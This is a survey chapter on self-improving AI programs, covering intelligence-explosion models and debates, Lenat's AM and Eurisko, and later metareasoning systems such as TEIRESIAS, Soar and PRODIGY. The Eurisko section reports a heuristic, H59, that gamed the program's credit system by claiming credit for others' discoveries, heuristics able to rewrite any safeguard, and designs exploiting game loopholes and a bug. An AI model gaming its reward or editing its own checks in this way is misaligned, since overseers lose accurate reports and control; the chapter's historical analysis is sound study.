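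The value of *k* also need not stay constant. Easy improvements tend to come first, which lowers it, but a new algorithm may allow improvements that the old one did not. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* suggests that returns diminish at every level, from hardware to learning methods, but that gains at around 30 sublevels might multiply. Thirty separate gains of 10 percent would then make a system about 17 times better, but only if the gains are independent. Making memory 10 percent faster, for example, does not speed up a program that is always waiting for the processor.

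Yudkowsky distinguished weak from strong self-improvement by where *k* comes from. In weak self-improvement, such as human culture, new knowledge makes it easier to find more, but the brains doing the finding have hardly changed. In strong self-improvement, the improver gets better too. He concluded that the history of culture is a poor guide to a seed AI, which could improve more slowly than exponentially at first and faster than exponentially later.

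### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff, who helped found the mathematical theory of learning from data, had already worked out a case of faster-than-exponential growth. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, starts from the point where artificial computer scientists are as productive as the whole human community of them. Let *c* be the size of the research community, with 1 as its size at the start, and let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. Then

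- d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*
- d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

The first equation means that people spend money at a constant rate *R* on more artificial scientists, and get more of them per dollar as computing becomes cheaper. By the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of scientists. Solomonoff chose *A* so that a community of size 1 would double *x* every four years, as in 1985. Combining the equations gives

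d*c*/d*t* = *R* + *A*(*c*² − 1)/2

When *c* is large, it grows at a rate proportional to its square, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. With *R* at 0.1, enough to buy a tenth of the original community each year at starting prices, *c* reaches infinity in about 11 years. Cutting *R* to 0.01 only delays this to about 21.5 years.

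Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would cut this to $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to *R* = 0.1, which puts the "infinity point" around 2036. He did not take the infinity literally, because infinities in science usually mean that the equations no longer apply. He expected the research community to grow at least a hundredfold, as long as new technologies kept making computing cheaper.

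The model also assumes that somebody has worked out how to build an artificial scientist. Solomonoff thought a general theory of problem solving could take 1 to 50 years. He noted that Newell and Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and that Lenat's Eurisko had not found good heuristics for itself.

### The dispute over returns

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects an argument that the two began on a blog in 2008. Robin Hanson, an economist, doubted that one AI project could pull far ahead of everyone else by improving itself. Economic growth has mostly come from many small innovations, which spread as people trade and copy each other. Hanson expected intelligence to be similar. Much of an AI's ability would come from detailed knowledge, and there would be few large insights left to find.

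Hanson imagined a company that makes a tool, uses it to make a better one, and plans to continue until it dominates the economy. Investors would be skeptical. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's laboratory, which in the 1960s built computer tools partly to help its own staff build better ones. It produced the mouse and other influential inventions but did not take over the computer industry.

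Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did not improve the most important part of the process, the engineer's brain. A mouse saves an engineer a little time, but the same brain still has to think of the next invention. This explains well why the work of Engelbart's laboratory did not lead to ever faster improvement. It does not show that an AI's work would, since an AI's improvements to itself might also be small.

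In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky restated the question as one about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Much of his evidence came from human evolution. Over about five million years, our ancestors' brains tripled in size relative to their bodies. Brains use a lot of energy, so selection would presumably have stopped favoring larger ones if the returns had fallen steeply. This is some evidence against a barrier just below the human level, but weaker evidence about self-improvement, because the brains were improved by natural selection, a process that did not become more intelligent as they did.

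The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that proponents have not given nearly enough evidence for such rapid and sustained growth. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists reported in 2020 that keeping up the usual rate of progress in chip density took about 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Solomonoff's model leaves this out because he assumed that a community of fixed size could keep doubling computing power every four years forever.

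The model can accommodate it, though. If progress slows as *x* rises, the second equation becomes d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*/*x*^β, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For large *c*, the community then grows at a rate proportional to *c*^(2/(1+β)), so *c* still reaches infinity in a finite time if β is less than 1. Bloom and his colleagues estimated β at about 0.2 for chips. At that value, each doubling of density takes about 15 percent more research effort than the last. If chips could do research, a doubling would eventually provide twice as many researchers for the same money, far more than the extra 15 percent needed.

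So the chip figures are compatible with an explosion, though they are often cited against one. But for the US economy as a whole, β is about 3, and the model gives growth slower than exponential. Much therefore depends on whether improving AI is more like improving chips or like raising productivity in general.

Thorstad also points out that large increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance. In chess, for example, multiplying the computing power by a constant factor adds a roughly constant number of rating points. But how modest the gains look depends partly on the scale. A 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one, so steady growth in rating points is exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence, and whether growth counts as explosive or merely steady may depend on which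 is used.

Bottlenecks seem to me the harder objection to answer in general, so it helps to put numbers on one.

If a research project spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for experiments, infinitely fast thinking only doubles its speed. Thorstad expects such limits, along with physical limits on hardware and energy, to slow self-improvement. A better researcher might need fewer experiments or learn more from each, so the waiting time could also shrink. Researchers would have to measure how much it shrinks, which has become more practical now that AI systems do part of AI research.

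## Lenat's AM and Eurisko

Unlike Good and Yudkowsky, the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat built a working program, called Eurisko, that revised some of its own rules for making discoveries. It grew out of AM, his 1976 program for exploring elementary mathematics. Both programs used heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing success. AM could not change its heuristics, and Lenat came to think this was why it stopped finding anything interesting.

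### How AM worked

AM stored each concept as a frame, a record with named slots. The frame for prime numbers had slots for a definition, examples, generalizations and conjectures. It also had a slot for the concept's worth, which AM set to 800 out of 1,000.

Lenat explains in *The Nature of Heuristics* (1982) that AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics. The concepts came with little more than definitions. Each had about 20 slots to fill, so AM began with around 2,000 small tasks, such as finding examples of equal sets.

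AM kept its tasks on an agenda, ordered by rating. A heuristic that proposed a task also attached a reason for it, and a task with several good reasons rose toward the top. AM took the top task and ran the heuristics that applied to it, which could fill a slot in a concept, define a new concept or add tasks to the agenda. Other heuristics rated how interesting a concept was. An operation, for example, was rated more interesting if its inputs and outputs were the same kind of thing.

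Lenat attached each of AM's 243 heuristics to the most general concept it applied to, so that AM didn't have to check all of them every time. For a task about composing two functions, AM used the heuristics attached to composition, then those for operations in general, then those for anything at all, without checking the ones about sets.

### From sets to prime numbers

AM tested random pairs of sets for equality and found hardly any that were equal. When over 90 percent of cases fail like this, one of its heuristics is to look for a looser version of the concept.

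The equality test took an element of the first set, checked that the second set also contained it, removed it from both, and repeated. If both sets ran out together, they were equal. AM loosened the test by dropping the check and removing any element from each set. The new test passed any two sets with the same number of elements, such as {a, b, c} and {x, y, z}, and so gave AM a concept of number.

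Lenat's *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (1983) describes a run in which AM arrived at multiplication in four different ways. One was repeated addition. Another was to count the pairs that take one element from each of two sets, so sets of three and four elements give 12 pairs. Running multiplication backward then gives divisors, since the divisors of 12 are the whole numbers that can be multiplied by a whole number to make 12.

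AM also had a heuristic for finding inputs to an interesting function that produce unusually large or small outputs. For divisors, this meant looking at numbers with very few of them. Every number that AM found with exactly three divisors, such as 4, 9, 25 and 49, was a perfect square. Their square roots, 2, 3, 5 and 7, are primes, the numbers with exactly two divisors.

AM found the primes a second way, by analogy between addition and multiplication. Every whole number above 1 is the sum of two smaller positive whole numbers, but some are not the product of two smaller ones. AM defined the set of these exceptions, which are the primes.

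In its longest run, which took an hour of processor time, AM defined 200 new concepts, and Lenat judged about half of them reasonable. AM conjectured that each number has only one factorization into primes and that even numbers are sums of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture. It proved neither, and it could not determine that unique factorization matters far more to mathematics.

### Why AM ran dry

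As AM moved into number theory, it still had only heuristics about sets. When it worked on twin primes, such as 11 and 13, it had to go back through primes, divisors, multiplication and addition to the union of sets before it found a concept with heuristics. It began to define concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat added a few dozen concepts from plane geometry, and AM soon stalled there too. Adding geometry heuristics delayed the stall.

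Lenat concluded that a program entering a new field needs heuristics for that field. He wanted his next program to find them for itself.

### Heuristics that change heuristics

Lenat expected AM's methods, which had worked on mathematical concepts, to work easily on heuristics if he treated them as one more subject. He admits in *EURISKO* that the results were repeatedly terrible. Each heuristic had an "if" part and a "then" part, written in the programming language Lisp, and many of these parts were more than a page long. Editing them nearly always produced something useless, much as Friedberg's changes to raw code had.

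Over about six years, Lenat broke these blocks of code into dozens of small slots. One slot holds a quick test of whether a heuristic might be relevant, and another holds a slower test of whether it is. Others specify what to print, what to conjecture and which new concepts to define. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, and edits began to produce usable heuristics. Eurisko also invented new kinds of slot, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

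A heuristic was now a frame like any other, with a worth and a record of its use, so a heuristic that worked on concepts could also work on heuristics. Lenat's heuristic H13, for example, is to make narrower versions of anything that has been useful only occasionally, by narrowing some of its slots. In mathematics it turned "compose two functions" into "compose a function with itself".

H13 had itself been useful only occasionally, so Eurisko applied H13 to H13. This produced 298 new versions, almost all worthless. Lenat then restarted Eurisko with the four new heuristics it had rated highest and let it do the same job again.

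| New versions of H13 | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower and potentially useful | 2 | 2 |
| Looked narrower but worked the same | 4 | 4 |
| Applied less often but did the same thing | 180 | 9 |
| Too narrow ever to apply | 107 | 20 |
| Harmful | 5 | 4 |

Two of the four new heuristics were narrower forms of H13 and replaced it in the second run. One of them changed only the slots that define what a heuristic does, whereas the original H13 could edit a heuristic's English description and count the result as a new version.

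Another of the four came from a mistake. Eurisko had dropped half of a condition in H13 to make it more general, and the altered rule kept adding tasks that Eurisko had already dealt with. A different heuristic detected the large number of untested concepts and deleted the altered rule. Eurisko then wrote a new rule against replacing "and" in the "if" part of a heuristic, which would have prevented the mistake.

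The second run took 9 minutes of processor time instead of 34. By Han and colleagues' standard this is recursive self-improvement, since Eurisko used its revised rules to make further revisions. But both runs produced two useful results, so the whole gain came from wasting less effort. The second run also repeated the job that had produced the new heuristics, which gave them an advantage. A different job would have been a better test, and a third run, starting from the best heuristics of the second, would have shown whether the gains continued.

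Eurisko had less success with the rest of its own code. Lenat stored its main loop as frames so that it could rewrite the loop, but every attempt caused bugs. Eurisko also learned that Lisp's EQ, which tests whether two things are the same object, is faster than EQUAL, which tests whether they have the same contents. It then replaced EQUAL with EQ in its code. Most of these changes introduced errors, but a few were improvements.

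### The heuristic that took credit for others' work

Eurisko recorded which heuristics had contributed to each discovery and raised their worth when the discovery was good. One of the first heuristics it created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what was so good about it. He watched it run and found that it did no useful work. Whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

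This kind of cheating was hard to stop because the heuristics could change any code in Eurisko, including any safeguard against it. Lenat finally put a small part of the program where the heuristics could not modify it. The sorting program described earlier needs a protected timer for the same reason.

Another heuristic that Eurisko created was to delete all machine-made heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible. This heuristic happened to be one of the first that Eurisko deleted.

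### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success was in Trillion Credit Squadron, a wargame based on the science fiction game Traveller. Each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, under more than 100 pages of rules. A ship has about 50 features with perhaps ten choices for each, so there are some 10⁵⁰ possible ships and even more possible fleets. Tactics hardly matter, so the better fleet usually wins.

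Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game's rules by hand, along with a conventional fleet of 20 large ships. The game's designers had concluded from their own computer model that about 20 huge ships was best. Eurisko changed the fleet, at first randomly, and simulated battles between the versions. After each battle it compared the two fleets and proposed design rules that would explain the result. If several rules fitted, it built new fleets that followed one and broke the others. The surviving rules guided later changes.

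Eurisko sometimes derived a good rule from a mistaken explanation. Ships with energy guns kept losing because enough armor makes a ship immune to those guns. Eurisko attributed the losses to the guns' inability to hit anything at long range, and concluded that a weapon with this defect is probably not worth buying in large numbers. Lenat still thought the advice was sound.

Eurisko's final design for the July 1981 tournament was a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armored and equipped with many small weapons. A typical opponent had about 20 ships, each with one enormous gun that was mostly wasted on small ships, since it could sink only one at a time. In the first exchange of fire, the opponent would sink about 15 of Eurisko's ships and lose five. After the second, the opponent would have 11 ships left and Eurisko 70. Three more exchanges would destroy the rest of the opponent's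 fleet.

The fleet also included a tiny ship that almost nothing could hit. Eurisko had found the idea when an awful fleet lost everything except a lifeboat, which the enemy could not destroy. In the final, Lenat told his opponent that if Eurisko's fleet were losing, he would leave this ship in front, withdraw and repair the others, and start the battle again, as often as necessary. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

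Many of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced its size to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and gave them 101, so they still had enough crew after the first hit. Lenat readily agreed that such findings had little to do with real naval warfare.

The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again with fast ships that had no armor. In a new tactic, damaged ships sank themselves to avoid slowing the fleet down. Many of the old designs were useless or illegal under the new rules, but the more general heuristics still helped, including one that favors nearly extreme choices, such as 96 ships when the limit is 100. The second win is better evidence of learning than the first, because Eurisko used what it had learned under one set of rules to win under another.

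According to the Alignment Forum wiki, which gives no source for this, the organizers then told Lenat that they would cancel the tournament if he entered again, and he agreed to stay away. In his paper, which he revised in October 1982, Lenat was still looking forward to the 1983 contest.

Lenat helped Eurisko win. The program spent 1,300 hours of processor time designing fleets, and after every 12 hours or so Lenat went through the results, removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko about 40%. He wrote that Eurisko had come up with all the unusual designs, but that neither of them could have won without the other. This split is his impression and doesn't come from comparing runs with and without his help. Lenat also doesn't report how well a simpler program would have done with the same simulator and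 random changes. The closest comparison is his simulation of biological evolution, in which random mutation made almost no progress and mutation guided by heuristics made rapid progress.

Lenat's inspections were therefore part of Eurisko's acceptance rule:

| Design | What may change | Proposer | Acceptance rule | Fixed core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM | Concepts, conjectures and tasks | Heuristics | Ratings of worth and interest | The 243 heuristics and the main loop |
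| Eurisko | Heuristics, kinds of slot and most of its code as well | Heuristics | Ratings of worth, simulations and Lenat's inspections | A small protected part |

### Circuit design

In *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons applied Eurisko to chips with several layers of components. Eurisko generated a device, worked out what the device did, and checked whether it could use that function. At first it combined small regions of semiconductor and quickly reinvented the standard transistor and the diode. These were easy to find because they had short descriptions in the language Lenat had given it. Gibbons, the electronics expert, thought this level was too detailed, so the team switched to paths of current.

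Heuristics about symmetry then led Eurisko to a device with only seven regions that computes two logical functions at once. One detects whether either of two inputs is on, and the other detects whether either is off. Lenat used the device as a building block for larger designs. About one candidate in 500 was interesting, and the search took roughly ten times as much processor time as designing the fleets had.

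Eurisko also produced a remarkably small design for a memory cell, but the design depended on a bug. Eurisko had removed some conditions from a test that examines neighboring squares on a grid, so squares on the right edge counted as neighbors of squares on the left edge. Lenat pointed out that the cell would still work if built on a Möbius strip, a band with a half-twist and its ends joined.

### Was it the heuristics?

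Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM, Lenat's first program, to illustrate a general complaint about AI research. They argued that researchers built large, impressive programs without always stating clearly what theory the programs embodied, which left others no stable base to build on. AM performed impressively, but they found its techniques obscure.

To judge the main claim made for AM, that general heuristics can lead a program to discoveries nobody planned, other researchers need to know exactly what the heuristics were and how much the starting concepts helped. Lenat defended himself by saying that he had written down nearly all the heuristics before any code, and had left out any that could help in only one situation. But he conceded that AM's discovery of arithmetic meant little. Its starting concepts included the bag, a collection that can contain the same item more than once, and bags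 are a natural way to represent the inputs to arithmetic.

The next article in the same issue was a reply, Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. It attributes much of AM's success to its representation, the form in which it stored mathematical ideas. In an example Lenat had given the year before, AM defined a "set of sets" with a few words of Lisp, which check that something is a set and that each of its elements is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" defines a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. AM was really exploring short Lisp programs. Lisp has close ties to mathematics, so useful concepts have short definitions, and a small edit to a definition often produces another useful concept.

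A second reason AM stopped making useful discoveries is that its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page as it built new concepts out of old ones, and small edits to them no longer produced anything useful. Lenat wrote that, seen this way, AM's success looked "much more like a fluke".

If the reply is right, AM's heuristics deserve less credit than Lenat first gave them, and the choice of language deserves more. The explanation is plausible because splitting the heuristics into short slots helped Eurisko, as it predicts. It would be stronger if someone had rewritten AM's concepts in a clumsier language and measured how much worse AM did. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed.

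In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) observed that AM's promise "was not borne out" and that no automated super-mathematicians had followed. He had rebuilt Eurisko at MIT as a program called Cyrano, which also started with sets and arrived at numbers.

### The recovered source code

Lenat never published Eurisko's code, and he later said he had not kept a copy. Some people came to doubt that the program had worked as he described. Lenat died in August 2023. That November, a programmer looked up some file names from his thesis on AM and found both programs in an online archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory. White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the files had been behind a password until Lenat's death.

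In 2024 another programmer got Eurisko running in Medley, a modern version of the Lisp system Lenat used, with almost no changes to the code. *EURISKO*, by seveno4, gives instructions for running the program on an ordinary computer.

Eurisko was a real program, and it still runs. Neither programmer reports that it has repeated any of its famous discoveries. The archive contains files related to Traveller, but Lenat designed the fleets on Xerox computers, and the version at Stanford may differ from the one that won. AM has a similar problem, as *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977* warns that one of the program's main files is much newer than the rest. Stanford also has Lenat's *AM coding in Interlisp* (1975), a printout that researchers could compare with the files.

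Now that the code is available, researchers can check Lenat's descriptions against what the programs do, which would partly answer Ritchie and Hanna's criticism. They could also run Eurisko for 1,300 hours without anyone removing its bad heuristics, to see how much of the 60 percent of the credit attributed to Lenat was due to him.

### Why Eurisko stalled

Eurisko did not keep improving. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts and found 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful ones specific to sets or numbers. In 1984 Lenat started Cyc, a project to enter everyday knowledge into a computer by hand, originally for Eurisko to use.

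Hanson and Yudkowsky drew different lessons from this. In a post quoted in a comment on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Hanson wrote that Eurisko had taught Lenat that "architecture is overrated", and that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. This fits Hanson's emphasis on detailed knowledge. In the debate collected by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky blamed the way Eurisko changed itself, which was by blind mutation or simple rules. Each improvement led to too few others, so its *k* in the earlier model was below 1.

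AM's trouble with geometry supports Hanson's view, since adding knowledge about geometry kept the program going for longer. But Eurisko could not produce decent heuristics until Lenat changed how it stored them by splitting their code into slots, which added hardly any knowledge about the world. In 1983 Lenat considered a good representation even more necessary than new heuristics. H13's attempt to improve itself fits Yudkowsky's account, because only two of its 298 new versions were potentially useful.

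The two explanations are compatible, because a program that knows very little can't do much better than change itself blindly. Giving a program like Eurisko far more knowledge, without altering how it changes itself, would help to separate them. Lenat hoped to get that knowledge from Cyc, and some recent systems get it from the language models they use to revise heuristics.

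## Programs that reason about their own reasoning

Lenat's Eurisko could rewrite most of its own code, but every change it made to its main loop caused bugs. From the 1970s to the early 1990s, other researchers built programs that could examine their own rules, proofs or running state. Such a program has an object level, where it reasons about its task, such as diagnosing an infection, and a metalevel, where it reasons about its own reasoning, for instance about which diagnostic rules to try first.

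### Rules about rules

Randall Davis wrote TEIRESIAS at Stanford to help experts add knowledge to rule-based programs. He developed it with MYCIN, a program that diagnosed bacterial infections. To answer a question, MYCIN collected every rule that could bear on it and tried them all, which would take too long with enough rules. In *Meta-Rules* (1980), Davis proposed adding rules about which rules to try.

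Davis swapped MYCIN's medical terms for investment terms to make his examples easier to follow. Rule 27 recommends Pacific Gas and Electric if the client wants a low-risk, long-term investment and a recession is coming. Predicting a recession can take a lot of computation. So if the leading economic indicators have been rising for several months, one meta-rule gives a low rating to any rule that mentions a coming recession.

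To apply this meta-rule, TEIRESIAS searches the source code of the rules it has collected. One line of Rule 27 is (SAME OBJCT RECESSIONONTHEWAY TRUE). A template for SAME shows that the attribute comes after the object, so TEIRESIAS can identify this line as a test for a recession. It then moves Rule 27 toward the end of the list.

The rating concerns whether Rule 27 is worth trying early, not whether it is correct. If Davis had instead added "the indicators have not been rising" to the rule's conditions, Rule 27 could never have applied while the indicators were rising, even if a recession was coming.

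Meta-rules can have their own meta-rules, to any number of levels, and TEIRESIAS stops at the first level that has none. Davis wrote only about a dozen meta-rules and found no use for a second level, though he hardly looked for one. MYCIN still had few enough rules to try them all, so he admitted that meta-rules were something like "a solution looking for a problem".

TEIRESIAS could also suggest changes to the rules themselves. Davis and Buchanan describe in *Meta-Level Knowledge* how it summarized the existing rules on a subject by recording which conditions tended to occur together. In one example, an expert entered a rule for when to invest in high technology, based on the client's tax bracket and how closely the client followed the market. Most existing rules with both conditions also included the client's investment experience, so TEIRESIAS offered to add a clause about that, and the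 expert agreed.

TEIRESIAS updated its summaries after each new rule, so later suggestions drew on more examples. But the summaries recorded only what rules usually looked like. The summary in this example covered six rules, and if all six had shared a mistake, TEIRESIAS would have suggested repeating it in the seventh.

### Proofs about proofs

Richard Weyhrauch's program FOL, also from Stanford, builds proofs in a dialogue with its user. *Prolegomena to a Theory of Formal Reasoning* (Weyhrauch, 1978), an early version of a paper he published in 1980, begins with a familiar argument. Given that Socrates is a man and that all men are mortal, FOL takes three steps to conclude that Socrates is mortal. It separates out the general statement, applies it to Socrates and draws the conclusion.

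FOL can also work with a metatheory, which is a theory about the sentences and proofs of another theory. Suppose the metatheory contains the theorem that, for any name *c* and properties *P* and *Q*, if "*c* is *P*" and "every *P* is *Q*" are theorems of the original theory, then so is "*c* is *Q*". FOL can take the two sentences about Socrates into the metatheory, apply this theorem to them, and return "Socrates is mortal" to the original theory as a proved statement. This movement between the two theories is called reflection. It replaces the three steps with one and works for any other name and properties, so FOL has in effect gained a new rule of inference.

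A mistake in the metatheory would let FOL prove false statements. A proof that everything the system proves is true would justify every shortcut at once, but by Löb's theorem, a consistent system cannot prove this about itself.

Harrison (1995) argued in *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving* that nobody had yet shown that reflection was very useful in practice, or that ordinary step-by-step proof was too slow. Ten years later, Georges Gonthier's computer-checked proof of the four-color theorem relied heavily on a form of reflection. Gonthier proved that certain checking programs were correct and then ran them in place of very long proofs.

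### A program that can inspect its interpreter

An interpreter is a program that runs another program step by step, keeping track of the expression it is working on, the current values of the variables (the environment) and what remains to be done with the result (the continuation). Most languages hide at least some of this from the program being run. In *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, Smith (1982) introduced 3-Lisp, a version of Lisp in which a program can inspect and change all three.

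Suppose a program multiplies the list 4, 7, 0 and 9 from left to right. When it reaches the 0, it still has to multiply the result by 7 and then by 4, and these two steps are part of the continuation. In 3-Lisp, the programmer can write a "reflective procedure" that receives the continuation as data. When the procedure meets a 0, it can discard the remaining multiplications and return 0 as the final answer. *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages* (des Rivières, 1983) defines a general tool for such jumps in a few lines.

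The 3-Lisp interpreter is itself a 3-Lisp program, so another copy of the interpreter runs it, and another runs that one, in an infinite tower. A finite computer can still run 3-Lisp, because above a certain level every interpreter only runs the standard interpreter code. The computer can leave those levels out. If a program needs one of them, the simplest method des Rivières describes is to start again with one more interpreter. In *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed* (1988), Wand and Friedman later explained the tower without using reflection.

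Smith had 3-Lisp working within a few weeks, then spent most of a year explaining why he had designed it that way. He estimated that putting the ideas into words took about ten times as much work as programming them. He expected the same difficulty in building a fully reflective system, because its designers would have to give it an explicit theory of how it works.

A program needs more than access to its own code to improve it. A 3-Lisp program can discard its pending multiplications, but a programmer had to notice that a zero makes them unnecessary. Davis supplied TEIRESIAS with its strategies, and FOL's users had to decide which theorems about proofs would make good shortcuts.

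### Soar's chunking

Soar, a program from the early 1980s, learns some of its rules from its own problem solving. Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985), in *Chunking in Soar*, describe Soar's only learning mechanism. When the program's rules do not determine what to do next, it reaches an impasse and sets itself the subgoal of resolving it. When it succeeds, it stores the result as a new rule, called a chunk.

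The Eight Puzzle has eight numbered tiles in a three-by-three frame, and a player slides them one at a time into the empty square. Suppose three tiles can move and Soar has no rule for choosing among them. It sets up a subgoal, tries out each move internally, and finds that one of them puts tile 5 in its final place. Soar then traces this result to two facts about the original position, that tile 5 was next to the empty square and that it belonged there. The chunk replaces the particular tile and square with variables, which gives the rule that if a tile is next to the empty square and belongs there, Soar should prefer to move it there.

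The next time this situation comes up, with any tile, the chunk applies and Soar avoids the impasse. Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1984), in *Towards Chunking as a General Learning Mechanism*, tested Soar on the Eight Puzzle, tic-tac-toe and part of a computer configuration task. Soar improved with practice, and what it learned in one situation also helped in others.

A chunk stores something Soar could already have worked out, given time. It also preserves any mistake in the original reasoning. In the Eight Puzzle, moving a tile into its final place is sometimes a mistake, because the player may have to move it out again to let other tiles past.

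Soar can also reach an impasse over how to pursue a subgoal, and a chunk learned from that impasse can help it resolve later impasses and form more chunks. This could count as recursive self-improvement by Han and colleagues' standard, although the chunking mechanism never changes.

### When learning makes a program slower

A program with more rules has more to check at every step. Suppose it takes 2 milliseconds to check whether a learned rule applies, and the program checks it at each of 1,000 steps. That costs 2 seconds. If the rule applies twice and saves 500 milliseconds each time, it saves 1 second, so the program loses one second overall. The rule is correct and helps whenever it applies, but the program would be faster without it. Steven Minton called this the utility problem, and he measured a rule's utility as

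utility = average saving × frequency of use − average cost of checking

Here the saving is 500 milliseconds and the frequency is 2 in 1,000, so the utility is 1 − 2 = −1 millisecond per step. The rule would have to apply four times in 1,000 steps to break even.

Minton worked on PRODIGY, a planning program that learns rules for guiding its search. After attempting a problem, it picks a choice that turned out well or badly and uses its knowledge of the task to prove why. For example, suppose it has to put block A on block B and block B on block C. If it puts A on B first, it must take A off before moving B. The proof does not depend on which blocks these are, so PRODIGY can turn it into a general rule to build towers from the bottom up.

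*Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1987) describes three ways to make search control rules save more time than they use. PRODIGY is selective about what it learns, rewrites a rule's conditions to make them quicker to check, and measures whether the rule saves time overall, discarding it if it doesn't.

For his 1988 thesis, Minton tested PRODIGY on stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling work in a machine shop. In all three, the learned rules reduced the total time PRODIGY took, including the time spent checking them. PRODIGY did worse when Minton turned off the measurement of utility. The exact speedup is harder to judge, because he stopped any attempt that ran past a time limit and counted it as taking only as long as the limit.

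Oren Etzioni, who had also worked on PRODIGY, later wrote STATIC, a program that derived rules from the description of a task without practicing on any problems. On Minton's three tasks, its rules were up to three times as effective as PRODIGY's, and it produced them 26 to 77 times faster. Much of what PRODIGY learned from experience was thus already implicit in the task descriptions people had given it.

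Soar had the same problem. Milind Tambe and colleagues found that some chunks took so long to check that Soar ran more slowly after learning them. They reduced the checking time by restricting how Soar could represent facts. In 1995 Robert Doorenbos developed a faster way of checking rules, which let Soar programs learn more than 100,000 of them. Soar could not have made either change by chunking, because chunking only adds rules.

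| Design | What may change | Proposer | Acceptance rule | Fixed core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEIRESIAS | The rules and the order of trying them | Meta-rules, rule summaries and experts | Certainty ratings for order, the expert's approval for new rules | The program that runs the rules |
| FOL | The available steps of proof | The user | Proof in the metatheory, or the user's decision to assume something | The basic logic and the reflection mechanism |
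| 3-Lisp | The state of the running program | Procedures the programmer writes | None | Error handling, input and output, memory management |
| Soar | Its rules | Chunking | None, since it keeps every chunk | Chunking and the handling of impasses |
| PRODIGY | Rules that guide its search | Proofs about past choices | Time saved minus time spent checking | The planner and the learning method |

### Deciding whether to think

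Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald extended this kind of accounting from learned rules to every computation a program might do. In their theory, which they called rational metareasoning, a computation is worth doing if the expected gain in the quality of the decision exceeds the cost of the time:

net value = expected gain from a better decision − cost of the time

Good, who had proposed the ultraintelligent machine, had earlier argued that a rational agent should take the cost of thinking into account.

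Suppose a driver can take route A, which always takes 30 minutes, or route B, which is equally likely to take 24 minutes or 42. Route B averages 33 minutes, so without more information the driver should take A. A traffic report would reveal how long B will take today. Half the time it would save the driver 6 minutes, and otherwise nothing, for an average of 3 minutes. The report is therefore worth reading only if reading it takes less than 3 minutes.

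*Rational Metareasoning* (Liu 1999), a summary of a chapter from Russell and Wefald's book, also lists computations that cannot change a decision. If the report could only show that route B takes 31 minutes or 35, the driver would take route A regardless, so even a very quick look at it would waste time.

Working out that the report saves 3 minutes on average also takes time, perhaps 10 seconds. By the same principle, the driver should first decide whether that calculation is worth 10 seconds. But this decision takes time too, so the driver should first decide whether to make it, and so on without end, and a driver who always followed the principle would never set off.

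Russell and Wefald stop this regress by using a fixed and deliberately simple procedure at the metalevel. The program estimates the value of each possible computation separately, as if it would have to act immediately afterward. It runs the computation with the highest value net of the time it takes, and repeats this until no computation is worth the time. Then it acts. The program does not evaluate whether the procedure itself is worth running, because its designers have already made that decision. They used the approach in a program for the board game Othello, which beat a standard search program while examining about a tenth as many positions, though that count leaves out the time spent choosing which positions to examine.

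Considering one computation at a time can make the program stop too early. Suppose route B crosses two bridges and takes 28 minutes, plus 6 for each bridge that is congested. Each bridge has an even chance of being clear. If the driver finds that one bridge is clear, B still averages 31 minutes and A remains the better choice, so checking either bridge alone appears worthless. But if the driver checks both, there is a one in four chance that both are clear and B saves 2 minutes, an average gain of 30 seconds. If each check takes 5 seconds, both are worth doing, yet Russell and Wefald's procedure would never do the first.

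The optimal choice of computations is itself too hard to compute, so *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) uses two estimates that are easier to obtain, the value of one more computation and the value of knowing everything. In the example, these are 0 and 30 seconds, and the value of continuing to check lies in that range. A learning algorithm sets the weight of each estimate from experience, so the program does not have to work out the weights for every decision.

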